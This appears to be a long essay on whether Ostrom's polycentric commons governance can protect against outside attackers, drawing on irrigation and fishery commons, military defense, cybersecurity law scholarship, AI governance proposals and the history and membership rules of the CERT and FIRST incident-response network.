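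Attackers can also join the group. The irrigation communities Ostrom studied in the Philippines screened anyone who wanted to buy or rent land. Some made newcomers sign a promise to obey the bylaws, which typically allowed the community to expel an offender and confiscate his land. This worked because a member had land to lose and neighbors who knew him. Online, a false identity is easy to create, and an expelled member can come back under another name. Attackers also have a reason to join, because they want to read the warnings that defenders share. A group can admit only people existing members vouch for, but it will then stay small and leave out many who need protection.

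Speed is another problem. The pumpers of the Raymond Basin took seven years to get from a lawsuit to a binding agreement, while a computer worm can spread around the world within hours. Attackers also adapt to defenses. In 2009, the Conficker worm's author released new versions that got around defenders' countermeasures. Defenders can deal with this by agreeing on emergency rules in advance. The Philippine irrigators let everyone draw water freely when there was plenty, switched to rotation when it was scarce, and in extreme dry spells gave the downstream communities the whole flow for several nights. In a cyberattack, someone also has to decide within minutes that the emergency has begun. A group that gives one office this power has accepted a single controller for that task, as Vincent Ostrom's theory allows.

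The hardest case is a mistake that nobody can undo. Groups that govern a commons learn by trial and error, which works only if they survive their errors. Some have also faced permanent damage. For example, pumping too much water from an aquifer can compact its sand and gravel so that it never again holds as much. But Californians had decades of warning from falling water levels, while the first release of a dangerous pathogen might come without any.

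Ostrom's closest example is the Japanese village of Shiwa. During a severe drought, any farmer who broke a dike could gain so much, and harm the others so badly, that the village needed complete compliance. Even the guards were tempted, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night, watching one another until the emergency was over. In another Japanese village, Yamanaka, inspectors who saw people stealing wood from the commons during the depression of the 1930s kept quiet out of sympathy. A commons community could forgive offenses when it expected to recover from the harm, but it turned to constant surveillance of everyone when one breach could be ruinous. Such surveillance is closer to Bostrom's remedy than to graduated sanctions, although Shiwa used it in only one village, for one drought, and the watchers and the watched were the same people.

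### Fishing grounds that had to keep outsiders out

Supporters of Ostrom's approach can reply that commons have always had to deal with outsiders, such as poachers and invading fleets. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom presents two Turkish fisheries, Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir, as failures, and an invading fleet did not cause the trouble in either, so they don't support this reply as they may seem to.

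Bodrum, on the Aegean coast, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. The government then encouraged some of the local fishers to build large trawlers, and it rarely enforced the law that kept trawlers three miles from shore. The trawlers' early profits attracted more boats until the fleet earned less than it spent. A fishing cooperative tried to mediate between the trawlers, the small boats and the newcomers, but it had disappeared by 1983. The ministry responsible for the fishing rules employed nobody to enforce them. The coast guard did patrol the Bay of Izmir, where the problem was division among the fishers, not trawlers. About 1,800 fishers belonged to rival groups, each cooperative represented only some of them, and they had no common body to agree on limits.

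Ostrom's account of Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, is a better test of whether users can keep newcomers out. The beach had room for only two of the village's huge nets at a time, and the fishers shared it by an elaborate rotation. A researcher who spent two years there never saw a dispute over whose turn it was. But the fishers could not limit the number of nets. In 1946 a government official agreed to a cap of 77, which slowed the growth for a while. In the 1960s two faction leaders used their connections to politicians to register 24 more. The other fishers changed the rotation to shut out the new nets, which led to a brawl at sea in 1966. The police then stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns, and the total rose to 108.

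Other fisheries have controlled access. The SES Library, an online collection of case studies at Arizona State University, describes a lagoon at Ayvalik-Haylazli in Turkey where the law gives one cooperative exclusive rights to the fish. Its members patrol the boundaries, apparently with success, since fishing has not come near the sustainable limit. At Alanya, also in Turkey, the fishing community is small enough to check for boats that do not belong.

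After officials declared six no-fishing zones in Gökova Bay in 2010, illegal fishing increased because nobody enforced them. In 2012 a conservation group began training local fishermen as rangers, gave them fast boats and had them work closely with the coast guard. *From Catastrophe to Recovery* credits the ranger program and other measures with conserving the fish stocks.

Local people can therefore police outsiders, but in these fisheries much depended on whether the government supported them. The law supported the lagoon cooperative and the coast guard supported the rangers, while in Mawelle the police took the newcomers' side. Poachers are also easier to police than hackers, because they have to bring boats into waters where local people can see them and the coast guard may be able to seize them. A poacher's chance of being caught may therefore be closer to the member's 30 percent than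 to the outsider's 1 percent.

### Polycentric military defense

Armed enemies are a harder test. Coyne and Goodman argue that national defense consists of many goods that protect areas of different sizes, rather than the single public good that textbooks say only a state can supply. A missile interceptor that protects New York cannot also protect Los Angeles, and a metal detector at one building does not protect the next one. They claim that with many independent providers, people on the spot can use local knowledge quickly, competition leads to experiments, no single failure brings down the whole system, and nobody gets a monopoly on force that they could use against the public.

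The case for dispersed defense relies mostly on examples. The passengers of Flight 93 kept the hijackers from reaching their target on September 11, 2001, while federal agencies struggled to respond in time. Black activists in the civil rights movement organized armed protection because they could not rely on the state to protect them. These cases show that dispersed defenders can act when a central authority fails or is itself the threat. They do not show that such defenders would do better overall, and the three other planes hijacked on September 11 hit their targets.

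To show that many threats are local, they wrote that Russia was not threatening to conquer all of Ukraine when it annexed Crimea. Russia's 2022 invasion of the rest of the country weakens that example.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a data set of 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to achieve full or partial success, which suggests that large numbers of people can organize against a regime or an occupier without one national hierarchy. But strikes and boycotts work against opponents who need the population's cooperation, and hackers and terrorists usually don't.

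Ukraine's resistance since 2022 is a harder test of the theory. *Polycentric defense, Ukraine style* applies the theory to the war and lists almost the same advantages, but replaces the dispersal of power with the ability to draw many kinds of people into the war effort. The early response to the invasion supports this last point. Chatham House's *How Ukraine’s invention and resilience confounds Russia* (2023) reports that more than 100,000 people volunteered for territorial defense units, which either reinforced the local police or fought the invaders on their own.

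The studies of local government also report advantages, but mostly for work behind the front. *Polycentric Governance In Practice* surveyed 204 local authorities about their response to the crisis and found evidence of polycentric mechanisms. PONARS Eurasia's *National Security in Local Hands* describes a survey in which 192 of the 241 responses came from municipalities outside the combat areas. Keudel and Huss (2026) conclude that resilience in a long war depends less on advance planning and hierarchy than on flexible links between government, civil society, business and local capacities.

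That is good evidence that capable local authorities can help a country keep functioning under attack. It is much weaker evidence about combat, where Ukraine has a national army under one command. Many early volunteers later joined that army, and Chatham House reported in 2023 that 90 percent of Western assistance went to the state.

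## How legal scholars applied the idea to cybersecurity, and what critics found

Unlike Ukraine's army, the companies, universities and households whose machines make up the internet have no single command. Scott Shackelford, a law scholar at Indiana University, where the Ostroms had worked, was among the first to ask whether polycentric governance could protect those machines.

### Shackelford's case for a mix of rules

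In *Toward Cyberpeace*, Shackelford (2013) argued that existing methods of managing cyberattacks were failing, and that a growing number of countries preferred to put governments in charge. He studied ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and top-level numeric addresses, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body of engineers who agree on technical standards without formal votes. He contrasted both with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency in which governments decide.

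By 2014, 42 states had ratified the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. A broader treaty would require governments to agree on what they are protecting, and they do not. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2014), in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, points out that Western governments speak of "cyber security", while Russia and China speak of "information security", which includes censoring material that democracies protect. These differences contributed to a vote of 89 to 55 against the Western side at an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012.

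The damage from cyberattacks is also spread unevenly. Shackelford, in *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks*, compares the problem to global warming. A few countries suffer much of the damage, while others become havens for criminals. The havens have little reason to sign a strict treaty, and without them it would bind mainly the countries that already cooperate. Shackelford took some hope from climate policy, where regional and bilateral efforts had developed alongside the United Nations process.

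If each state instead controls its own part of the internet, a government that can inspect all traffic for attacks can also inspect it for dissent. In *Exploring the Meaning of Cyber Peace*, Shackelford (2014) looked for a middle ground between "Internet sovereignty and freedom" that would respect human rights and still secure vital systems. He warned that none of his suggestions was a complete solution. His book *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations* (2014) examines whether polycentric regulation can make the participants more accountable through bottom-up action. His approach includes laws, norms, market incentives, self-regulation, partnerships and cooperation between governments.

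Household devices show how the mix might work. In the Mirai attack, hackers took over smart light bulbs and other connected devices and used them to crash important internet services. An owner may never notice that his bulb was hijacked, so he has no reason to pay more for a safer one, and manufacturers have little reason to make one.

A law can set a minimum, as California did by requiring "reasonable" security features in connected devices from 2020. Technical bodies can set out good practice in frameworks, which Ohio encourages companies to use. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. Shackelford argued that self-regulating groups adapt faster than legislatures, but that small communities can ignore the harm they do to others. He concluded that bottom-up governance, with common standards and baseline rules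 against free riders, "may be the best-case scenario" for connected devices.

Craig and Shackelford (2015), in *Hacking the Planet, the Dalai Lama, and You*, applied the idea to technical weaknesses in the internet's infrastructure, code, and protocols (the shared rules by which computers exchange data). They argued for action at several levels and presented the article as a way to start a discussion that nobody had yet had.

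Shackelford's later work found that only some of Ostrom's principles suit connected devices, and it also shows how loosely the others fit. In discussing the principle of matching benefits to costs, he cites a finding that companies' shares fell by about 1.1 percent on average around the announcement that hackers had stolen customers' financial data. He argues that if such losses are too small to make companies spend more on security, the market has failed and regulators should step in. But the average loss was $607 million, a large sum to a board. The stronger argument for regulation is that the share price reflects the company's own losses and leaves out most of the harm to its customers.

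He suggests that companies such as Microsoft could do the monitoring, and points to an accord in which more than sixty companies promised not to let their products be used to attack civilian infrastructure. The accord sets a standard for the signatories' own conduct, but someone else still has to check whether they keep it. He also suggests the courts, whose rulings gradually define what "reasonable" care means, though they usually act after the damage and only when someone brings a case.

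Most of this work accurately describes how multiple bodies make rules for the internet and recommends that they work together. There is much less evidence that this arrangement produces better security. ICANN, the IETF and the ITU all operate on the same internet, so comparing them cannot show which model leads to fewer successful attacks. In 2013, Shackelford claimed only that polycentric analysis "may provide new insights".

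The goal has also become broader, which makes the idea harder to test. In *Cyber Peace*, Shackelford, Douzet and Ankersen define "positive cyber peace" by four pillars: human rights, wider internet access with good security practices, stronger governance through collaboration among many parties, and stability with sustainable development. Since collaboration is part of the definition, an arrangement with more of it counts as more peaceful even if attackers get in just as often.

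### Owners, markets and loosely coupled regimes

In *Patching security governance*, van Eeten (2017) considers the control exercised by Shackelford's two main cases, among other institutions, very limited. He distinguishes between talking about governance and controlling something. The IETF decides on its own procedures and publishes standards, but it cannot make anyone use them. He writes, "Standards that are ignored do not constitute governance."

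His example is the domain name system, the directory that turns a web address into the numeric address of a computer. An attacker who forges an answer can send a bank's customers to a fake site. A security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check that an answer is genuine. By 2017 it was more than 20 years old and its supporters had promoted it for at least a decade, but few owners of ordinary domains used it.

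ICANN has power over the companies that run and sell domain names because it has contracts with them, but it has none over the owners of the machines that look names up. According to one count that van Eeten cites, 28 million of these machines answered requests from anyone. Attackers send them small requests that seem to come from a victim, and the machines flood the victim with much larger replies.

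Control therefore lies mainly with the owners of networks and systems. Of the around 45,000 companies that host websites, nearly all are absent from forums on internet governance. The large companies that do attend tend to send policy staff, who do not run the systems. Each owner decides which risks to fix, which to accept and which to leave for others to suffer. In the areas he studied, van Eeten found private owners voluntarily dealing with part of the harm that poor security does to others, mostly through informal networks. He adds that no one thinks this is enough.

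Van Eeten also saw little sign of a government takeover. Western states had greatly expanded their own hacking, but their defense policies still relied on voluntary action by private owners. He was describing 2017, and he acknowledged that debate can shape norms and that states can pass laws to give themselves more control.

Van Eeten's findings fit half of the definition of polycentric governance. Thousands of owners hold authority in their own right, as Carlisle and Gruby require, but an owner who leaves a machine open to abuse and never hears from the victims is not taking account of the other centers. His work suggests looking for polycentric governance among the people who can disconnect a machine, and asking what makes them respond to one another.

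Kuerbis and Badiei's *Mapping the cybersecurity institutional landscape* (2017) sorted the same activities by how people organize them. In a market, people buy protection, such as security software or consulting, under contract. In a hierarchy, an authority compels them, as when a state passes a law or a company gives orders to its staff. In a network, they negotiate and cooperate voluntarily with no authority over them, as when internet companies fight spam together. Kuerbis and Badiei found that markets and networks were strong and that hierarchies had a more limited role.

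Hierarchies had trouble building in security beforehand when buyers didn't demand it, as with secure internet identifiers. Cleaning up after an attack worked under several combinations of governance, including in efforts against botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. One plausible reason is that a victim of an attack wants help at once, whereas the owner of a domain may see no benefit from securing it until many others do the same.

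Kuerbis and Badiei accept that polycentric theory describes complicated arrangements well, but object that it does not explain why one form of governance appears instead of another. They prefer an economic explanation, that people tend toward the form in which agreements take the least time and money to reach and enforce. Suppose a worm is spreading, and two network engineers who trust each other can exchange a list of infected machines in a minute. A contract for each list would take weeks, so they cooperate through an informal network instead. If the fix would cost one of them a million dollars and help only others, trust will probably not be enough, and that engineer may need payment or a legal order.

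Kuerbis and Badiei also disagree with Shackelford about the role of governments. Shackelford and Kastelic (2016), in *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace*, examined 34 national cybersecurity strategies and saw a growing consensus that nations bear increasing responsibility for security. Kuerbis and Badiei question the basis for that consensus, writing that many calls for a larger state role simply start from the latest vulnerability and treat it as reason enough for governments to act. But their map does not show that the existing mixture is sufficient. They offer it as a starting point for research on whether the form of governance explains differences in the level of security.

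Nye uses the term "regime complex" for a loosely coupled set of regimes, each with its own norms and procedures. A regime complex falls between a single treaty and a collection of unconnected practices. A fairly coherent, hierarchical regime governs the technical work of keeping the internet connected, while crime, espionage, privacy and war each have different rules and participants. IT-Online quotes his conclusion that a single overarching regime is unlikely "any time soon".

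Nye's "regime complex" is looser than polycentric governance, since two regimes can belong to the same complex even if neither has much authority and they rarely adjust to each other. He also doubted that Ostrom's findings carry over to much of cyberspace, because it is very large, has a huge number of users, and changes in ways that people understand poorly. The early internet was more like the villages Ostrom studied. Its users knew one another, so nobody thought it necessary to build in a way to verify identity.

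Nye did find sanctions in one area, the financial sector. Banks and financial firms take trading rights away from repeat offenders, and they slow connections and raise costs for addresses linked to suspicious behavior. These firms have something valuable to withhold, because offenders who want to trade have to come back to them.

### Partnership with government and shared authority

A partnership between government and companies is polycentric only if more than one participant can make binding decisions. Many governments call cooperation with companies a partnership, and the phrase "polycentric partnerships", which Shackelford (2015) used, can blur the distinction. Suppose a ministry invites power companies to a monthly meeting on cyberattacks. If the companies can only give advice and the ministry then writes the rules, the ministry is the only decision center. The companies' own association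 becomes a second one if it can write a rule, check compliance and punish a member without the ministry's permission.

*Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* (Carr, 2016) examines the United States and Britain, where governments have repeatedly called these partnerships the "cornerstone" or "hub" of their strategy. The idea emerged in the 1990s, when private ownership of the internet and other vital systems seemed good for the economy. Successive American presidents relied on it without defining what the partners owed each other. Carr compared policy documents with anonymous interviews, conducted over 18 months, with officials, infrastructure operators and security companies. She used the interviews only as supporting evidence.

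She found that the two sides expected different things of each other. Politicians were reluctant to claim the authority to impose tougher security by law, and companies did not want responsibility or liability for national security. A power company may protect itself well enough to stay profitable, while the government expects it to withstand an attack by a foreign state. If the power then fails, each side can say that the missing protection was the other's job. Such a partnership may have several participants but no decision center for the most expensive duties.

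In *Partnerships without polycentricity* (2026), Sukma tested the distinction between partnership and polycentric governance on the national cybersecurity strategies of Japan (2021), Singapore (2021) and Australia (2023). Sukma read each document in full and used 22 labels to code passages that each expressed a single idea, which produced 573 coded segments. Some labels marked forms of partnership, such as sharing information or helping to develop policy. Three marked polycentric governance: the involvement of many parties, decentralized decisions and overlapping jurisdictions. A passage counted as involvement of many parties only if it gave companies a binding or rule-making function. If companies only advised the government, the passage counted as partnership.

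| Strategy | Coded segments | Polycentric references | Partnership references | Polycentric, per 100 segments | Partnership, per 100 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 251 | 47 | 16 | 19 | 6 |
| Australia | 222 | 28 | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| Singapore | 100 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

Every passage Sukma coded as polycentric concerned the involvement of many parties. None concerned decentralized decisions or overlapping jurisdictions, the two features most central to the theory. In Japan, companies and universities take part through formal channels, but within limits set by the state. Australia has the most partnerships, for purposes such as joint investment and responding to attacks, but its government still sets priorities and regulatory standards. Singapore is centralized at home but works with many partners abroad, especially through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Sukma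 concludes that partnerships help governments carry out their plans but do not by themselves spread authority.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of segments suggests. Sukma coded everything alone, then reviewed it once more and rechecked about 15 percent against the definitions, so it is unknown whether another reader would have applied the same labels. The counts of the two kinds of reference are also not comparable, because one passage could count twice as polycentric but only once as a partnership. Sukma presents Singapore as the country that emphasizes partnerships least, but its strategy is short and, for its length, mentions them about as often as Japan's does.

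Sukma also writes in the abstract and conclusion that decentralized decisions and overlapping jurisdictions "emerge" through international cooperation and other channels. No coded segments support those statements, so they are interpretation, as Sukma acknowledges in the account of the method. The zeros may mean that the countries really lack these features, or that governments don't describe them in a strategy. A central government writes such a document to show that it has a plan, so it has little reason to mention that another body can overrule it or that two agencies have the same job. Sukma notes that the study shows how governments imagine governance, not how it works in practice. The zeros are therefore a good reason not to call these strategies polycentric, but they don't show who has final authority when a Japanese bank or an Australian port is attacked.

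### The same argument about AI

The debate over governing AI began with a similar choice, between one central body and many separate ones. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp looked for lessons in international trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body would have more political weight and would spare countries from sending delegates to many overlapping forums. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would face a common problem with treaties, which is that strict rules drive countries away and rules everyone can accept are often weak. The three thought a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that getting stuck with a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and recommended watching whether the separate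 institutions began to organize themselves.

*Global AI governance: barriers and pathways forward* (2024), by Huw Roberts and colleagues, responded to later proposals for a world AI agency. They argued that rivalry between states, dysfunctional international institutions and disagreement over priorities made an ambitious new body unrealistic. They preferred to strengthen existing institutions, which they described, in Nye's term, as a weak regime complex.

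Both papers are mainly about how governments can agree and keep up with the technology, but the choice between one central body and many also affects how easily attackers can succeed. One central body gives them a single target to hack, bribe or pressure, while many bodies with different rules let them look for the weakest one. Which danger is greater depends on whether the harm stays where it starts. If a model developed under lax rules can be used anywhere, other countries' strict rules protect them less.

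In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies Ostrom's principles to AI. He proposes that the people who produce and depend on AI resources govern them together, as a third option between company ownership and state regulation. He divides those resources into data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy, and asks which of Ostrom's eight principles an institution fulfills for each. For example, a data cooperative can work like a credit union whose members control how others use their pooled data. Copying a data set does not use it up, but Garrido-Merchán argues that the labor to check, document and host it is limited, so the people who do that work need rules about who contributes.

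In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) applies the principles inside companies. He asks how a company can get its employees and its AI agents (programs that act with some independence) to serve the whole organization instead of their own narrow goals. He uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which splits the change in a population's average score into a part due to competition between groups and a part due to competition within them.

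Suppose a company has two teams of two AI agents, each scored by how much it helps the company. One team's agents score 4 and 2, and the other's score 2 and 0, so the average is 2. The company makes eight new copies of its agents, six from the better team and two from the other. But within each team, the less helpful agent takes credit for the other's work and gets more of the copies. If the first team's agents get 2 and 4 copies, and the second team's get 0 and 2, the new generation still averages 2, because competition within the teams cancels the gain from competition between them. If a rule against taking credit made the copies equal within each team, the average would rise to 2.5. Harré treats Ostrom's principles as rules of this kind, which change which behavior is rewarded.

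Neither framework accounts for an outside attacker. Garrido-Merchán names four difficulties: companies that falsely call their models open, the shortage of computing power, free-riding, and the strain that growth puts on sustainability. Harré's equation has terms for groups, people, AI agents and the interaction between them, but none for an adversary who belongs to no group in the company. The omission matters especially for shared models. A criminal who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, leaves them intact for everyone else, so a community that watches only for damage to its resource would find nothing wrong, and he would keep his copy even if the community expelled him.

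## Computer emergency response teams and the FIRST network

A computer emergency response team, also known as a CERT or CSIRT (computer security incident response team), takes reports of outside attacks from the people it serves and helps them recover. Companies, universities and governments run hundreds of these teams, and many cooperate through FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Although a team in one country cannot give orders to a team in another, they have worked together since 1990, which shows that defenders can cooperate under shared rules without a common authority.

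### Two worms

On November 2, 1988, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to the next) spread to thousands of internet-connected computers running certain versions of the Unix operating system. Its copies kept the machines so busy that they could do little else. It exploited software flaws and misplaced trust, since many computers let in users of "trusted" machines without a password. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke 2020), a history of incident response up to 2005, describes how computer scientists across the United States spent two days stopping the worm by email and telephone. They sometimes wondered whether a file offered as the fix was itself a virus, or whether a caller was really from MIT. They succeeded largely because many of them already knew one another.

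Robert Morris, the graduate student who wrote the worm, had intended a harmless experiment. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, he was the first person convicted under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He received a fine, probation and community service.

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that sponsored the internet, then set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on a handshake agreement. The Defense Department announced it on December 6, 1988, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week the center had four part-time staff. Some had no experience in computer security, so they wrote down what callers told them and passed it to people who did. Callers who trusted the center could now get information to experts they didn't know personally.

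William Scherlis, who was involved from the start, told Communications of the ACM that the idea was to create a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public. The founders expected many such centers, each serving its own network or organization. The Energy Department opened one in February 1989.

In October 1989 a second worm, called WANK for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", spread through computers on DECnet, a different kind of network. Analysts at several sites studied it separately and, because of small errors, did not realize they were all looking at the same worm. Responders later said they could have acted faster if they had been able to share information with people they trusted.

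In 1990, CERT/CC and ten other teams formed the "CERT System" to coordinate better. Nine of the eleven were US government agencies. The name suggested that CERT/CC was in charge, so in 1992 the members changed it to FIRST. Membership became global slowly. In 1996, 42 of the 59 members were American. Japanese and Korean teams joined in 1998, South American teams in 2002 and African teams in 2010.

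### The path of an incident report

Teams label the information they send with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains. RED information is only for the individuals who receive it. Recipients may share AMBER information with people in their own organization and its clients who need to know, while AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. They may share GREEN information with fellow defenders but not publicly, and anyone may publish CLEAR information, formerly labeled WHITE. The sender chooses the label, and recipients must ask the sender before sharing the information more widely than it allows.

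Suppose an intruder breaks into a hospital's network in Ghana through an unknown flaw in its file-sharing software and copies patient records to a rented server in South Korea.

1. The hospital's technicians disconnect the machine, save its logs and note the internet address of the Korean server. They send a report to Ghana's national team and mark it AMBER.
2. The national team warns the other hospitals it serves, as the label allows. It also wants to contact Korea, which the label does not allow, so it asks the hospital. The hospital agrees on condition that nobody mentions its name.
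3. The national team finds its Korean counterpart through FIRST's directory of members. It sends the server's address and the times of the connections in an encrypted message, with a digital signature that shows who sent it.
4. The Korean team asks the company that rents out the server to preserve its contents and take it offline. The company agrees. Its staff find files from victims in six other countries, and the Korean team tells the national team of each.
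5. The Ghanaian team also sends the logs to the product security team at the software's maker. The engineers there reproduce the flaw and write a fix, and they ask everyone to keep quiet until it is ready. If the maker had not answered, the Ghanaian team could have asked CERT/CC to step in, because coordinating between software makers and the people who find flaws is part of its work.
6. The maker releases the fix with an advisory marked CLEAR. The national team forwards it to every hospital in the country. The first hospital installs the fix, reconnects its machine and reports whether the intruder has come back.

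Everyone in this chain acted on a request, so any of them could have stopped the process by refusing. In a real case from 1991, two hackers in Denmark tried to get into NASA computers. NASA told CERT/CC and the computing center that ran Denmark's research network, and the center identified and caught the hackers with help from CERT/CC and the Danish police. Neither CERT/CC nor NASA could have arrested anyone in Denmark. The case also led to the creation of a response team for the Danish network that summer, and the team had joined FIRST by 1993.

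Teams may also be slow to answer requests. Candidates for FIRST membership assess themselves with a checklist called SIM3, which calls for a person to answer another team's report within two working days. But FIRST requires a minimum score on only 11 of the checklist's items, and the two-day response is not one of them.

European teams tried to speed up the exchange of incident reports by designing a common format, IODEF, that computers could process. The Internet Engineering Task Force made it a standard in 2007. By then it had so many options that two teams could describe the same attack in different ways, so partners had to agree separately on how to fill it in. Slayton and Clarke found that most exchanges remained fairly slow and depended on trust between particular teams.

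### How a team gets in

FIRST's 11 member teams in 1990 formed 55 pairs, so they could all get to know one another. With 824 teams there are 339,076 pairs, so newcomers need somebody to vouch for them. Under the 1992 rules, an existing member nominated a new team and two-thirds of the steering committee had to approve it.

The process has grown since then. The version FIRST (2023) published has 15 steps and takes an estimated seven months. The candidate finds two member teams willing to sponsor it, and the main sponsor must come from outside the candidate's parent organization. The sponsor visits, in person or by video, and reviews the SIM3 results, which must show, among other things, that the team has a mandate from its management and has defined whom it serves. Both sponsors write letters of support. FIRST's secretariat and membership committee check the file, all member teams have about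 two weeks to object, and the board votes.

In *FIRST Site Visit Requirements and Assessment*, Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues (2020) explain that the main purpose of a site visit to a candidate team is to protect the confidentiality of what members tell one another. The sponsor looks at how the candidate classifies, stores and destroys sensitive information, who can enter its rooms and whether its funding will last. The sponsor is there to establish facts, "not to investigate or judge", and the visit does not make a team trusted. The steering committee could admit a team regardless of the result.

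FIRST strongly recommends that members follow the Traffic Light Protocol and its own code of ethics, but requires neither. However, it asks applicants how they handle other people's information and expects the answer to cover their use of the protocol. This makes the protocol, the network's most important rule for passing on information, close to a condition of entry. Members also agree to check their own directory entries once a year.

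The usual penalty for leaking a RED report is a loss of trust, and the sender may never contact the team again. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who helped found Germany's academic team, recalled a half-serious saying at FIRST that members trust a team only as far as they can throw its staff. Members build more trust over time by working and eating together. Ken van Wyk, an early member of CERT/CC, credited the dinners after small technical meetings for this trust. A European training course added a Friday-night social event because students asked for more time to get to know one another.

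### The European attempt at a central office

European teams found Pittsburgh too far away to coordinate their work, partly because of the time difference. From 1997 to 1999 they ran their own central office, EuroCERT, with money from the association of European research networks. Several teams felt it was too "top-down" and competed with their own work. Some wanted it only to pass on messages, while others expected it to handle incidents. It closed in September 1999, and team representatives agreed that their needs differed too much for a permanent center.

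They kept the meetings, which became a task force called TF-CSIRT, and created a service called Trusted Introducer to check newcomers. A team could be "listed", meaning other teams recognized it as genuine, or pay for accreditation, which required the service to check its practices. By 2006 the service had listed 92 teams and accredited 48. TF-CSIRT still lists teams for free if they have two sponsors and win a vote of the full members. The European Union later added a network of national teams established by law.

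Asian and Pacific teams founded APCERT in 2003. They borrowed ideas from the European scheme but charged no fees, because members' wealth varied so much. Japan's team, as secretariat, in effect paid for the free membership. An applicant became a general member if the steering committee raised no objection within seven days. APCERT also handled incidents and translated between members' languages, which the European teams no longer tried to do together.

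The same teams kept meeting after EuroCERT failed and built its replacement, so the failure was not due to a breakdown in cooperation. They rejected a shared office for handling incidents but kept one for checking credentials. This resembles the split between patrol and crime laboratories in Elinor Ostrom's police studies. However, EuroCERT is only one case, and its trial lasted only about two years.

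### Size, special interest groups and a failed vote

FIRST had 188 members in 41 countries in 2007 (Houle, 2007). A 2017 presentation listed 387 teams in 83 countries (FIRST, 2017). At the end of 2025, FIRST had 824 teams, and its community, including individual members, covered 116 countries (FIRST, 2026). By March 2026, it had more than 837 teams (Salivio, 2026). Members include national teams and companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung.

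Volunteers from member teams, and sometimes outsiders, do much of the technical work in special interest groups that write common guidance. SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) counts more than 30 of these groups. One maintains the Traffic Light Protocol and published example uses in 2026. Another maintains a score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a given flaw. Microsoft has built this score into one of its security products. FIRST also publishes forecasts of how many new flaws will be recorded worldwide. In May 2021, a group for software makers' product teams absorbed an older industry consortium, according to FIRST's *Press Releases*. The guidance is not binding, so it spreads only if teams and companies find it useful.

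The member teams hold formal power. They elect the board and vote on the bylaws, while individual members cannot vote. On June 15, 2026, at the annual meeting in Denver, the board proposed three amendments. The teams agreed to separate the jobs of treasurer and chief financial officer and to rename the individual members, then called liaisons. The third amendment, which would have cut the board from ten members to nine and extended board members' terms to three years, failed to get the required two-thirds majority.

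A board member then ran an anonymous survey. According to FIRST's summary, members wanted clearer reasons for such changes, a written transition plan and more time before a vote. Only 55 people answered, so they may not represent the more than 800 teams. But the vote shows that the rule constrains the leadership, which asked for a change to its own terms and did not get it. The ten board members come from at least seven countries, including the Dominican Republic, Japan and Uruguay.

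Members also pay for the organization. A team's annual fee will rise from $2,800 to $3,000 for 2027 through 2029.

### Ostrom's principles in the network

| Principle | In the FIRST network | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Sponsors, a visit and a board vote decide who joins, and each team states whom it serves | Many victims of attacks belong to no member team |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Regional bodies set their own entry rules, and sponsors expect different things of a university and a bank | Local variety makes automatic exchange harder |
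| A say in the rules | Teams vote on bylaws, and volunteers write the guidance | Individual members have no vote |
| Monitoring | A sponsor inspects each candidate | Later checks depend mostly on what partners happen to notice |
| Graduated sanctions | Teams tell a careless partner less, or stop writing to it | Other teams may not learn why |
| Cheap conflict resolution | The secretariat takes objections to a candidate back to its sponsors | A dispute in the middle of an attack leaves no time for a procedure |
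| Right to organize | Many governments support the teams or run one | A government can also make cooperation illegal |
| Nested authorities | Company, national, regional and global bodies each handle part of the work | A missing national team breaks the chain |

FIRST fits Ostrom's design principles best on boundaries, members' say in the rules and nesting, and least on monitoring. Members do monitor one another, since existing members sponsor and inspect candidates, but the inspection takes place before a candidate has received any secrets to leak. If a warning later reaches the attackers, the sender may be unable to tell which of its many recipients passed it on, whereas a farmer who leaves an irrigation gate open is much easier to identify.

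### What the network cannot do

No team can make another team, a hosting company or a software maker act, so it has to ask, and requests work best when the other side has something to lose. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA was subsidizing Australia's internet connection, and the universities risked losing research funding if they failed to stop the attacks. The universities worked together to stop the hackers and decided to form a permanent team. The Australian government refused to fund it, so they started AusCERT in March 1993 on a tiny budget. A company that rents servers to criminals and loses nothing by it has no such reason to cooperate, and stopping it requires the police or a court, as in Denmark.

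Volunteers do much of the shared work, and their time is limited. One special interest group helps civil society organizations that come under attack. In July 2026 FIRST reported that the group was active again after "an involuntary period of hibernation". Its members could help only when their jobs allowed it, so the group had applied for a grant to hire one person to handle requests and another to reach organizations that did not know help existed.

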